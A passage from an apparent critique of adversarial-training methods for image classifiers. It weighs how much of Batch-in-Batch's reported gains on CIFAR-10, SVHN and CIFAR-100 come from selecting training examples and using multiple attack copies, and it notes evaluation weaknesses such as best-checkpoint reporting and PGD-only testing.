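The greedy rule gained more than three points on CIFAR-10 and nine on SVHN. So a single attack can produce gains as large as those some papers credit to mixtures. But spreading out the starts seems to contribute little. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, plain PGD training gave 30.7%. Using several copies with independent random starts and the greedy rule gave 32.5%, and spreading out the starts raised this to 33.4%. That 0.9-point gain is about as large as the standard deviation across three runs. With FGSM-style training, spreading out the starts added only 0.2 points.

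The checkpoint rule's results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. The rule starts from the same variety of copies, but with one selected copy per image it hardly improved on plain PGD. Most of the greedy rule's advantage probably comes from leaving out examples that the model already classifies correctly and using several copies of the others. Adding I-FGSM and MIM to PGD also produces several copies of each image, so a researcher could mistake the effect of the extra copies for a benefit of mixing algorithms.

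On CIFAR-100, the greedy rule lowered accuracy by two points, perhaps because it discarded useful examples from classes that already had few. The extra copies also lengthen training, though not in proportion to their number, because the computer processes them in parallel. With one-step attacks, four copies roughly doubled the training time.

*Batch-in-Batch* reports the best accuracy each network reached on the test set, which makes all the figures somewhat too high, and it tests only with PGD. Testing only with PGD matters more for a method that selects its training examples. GAIRAT, which also changes how much each example counts, beat ordinary PGD training by seven points under PGD in tests by Khamaiseh and colleagues, but fell almost six points behind it under AutoAttack.
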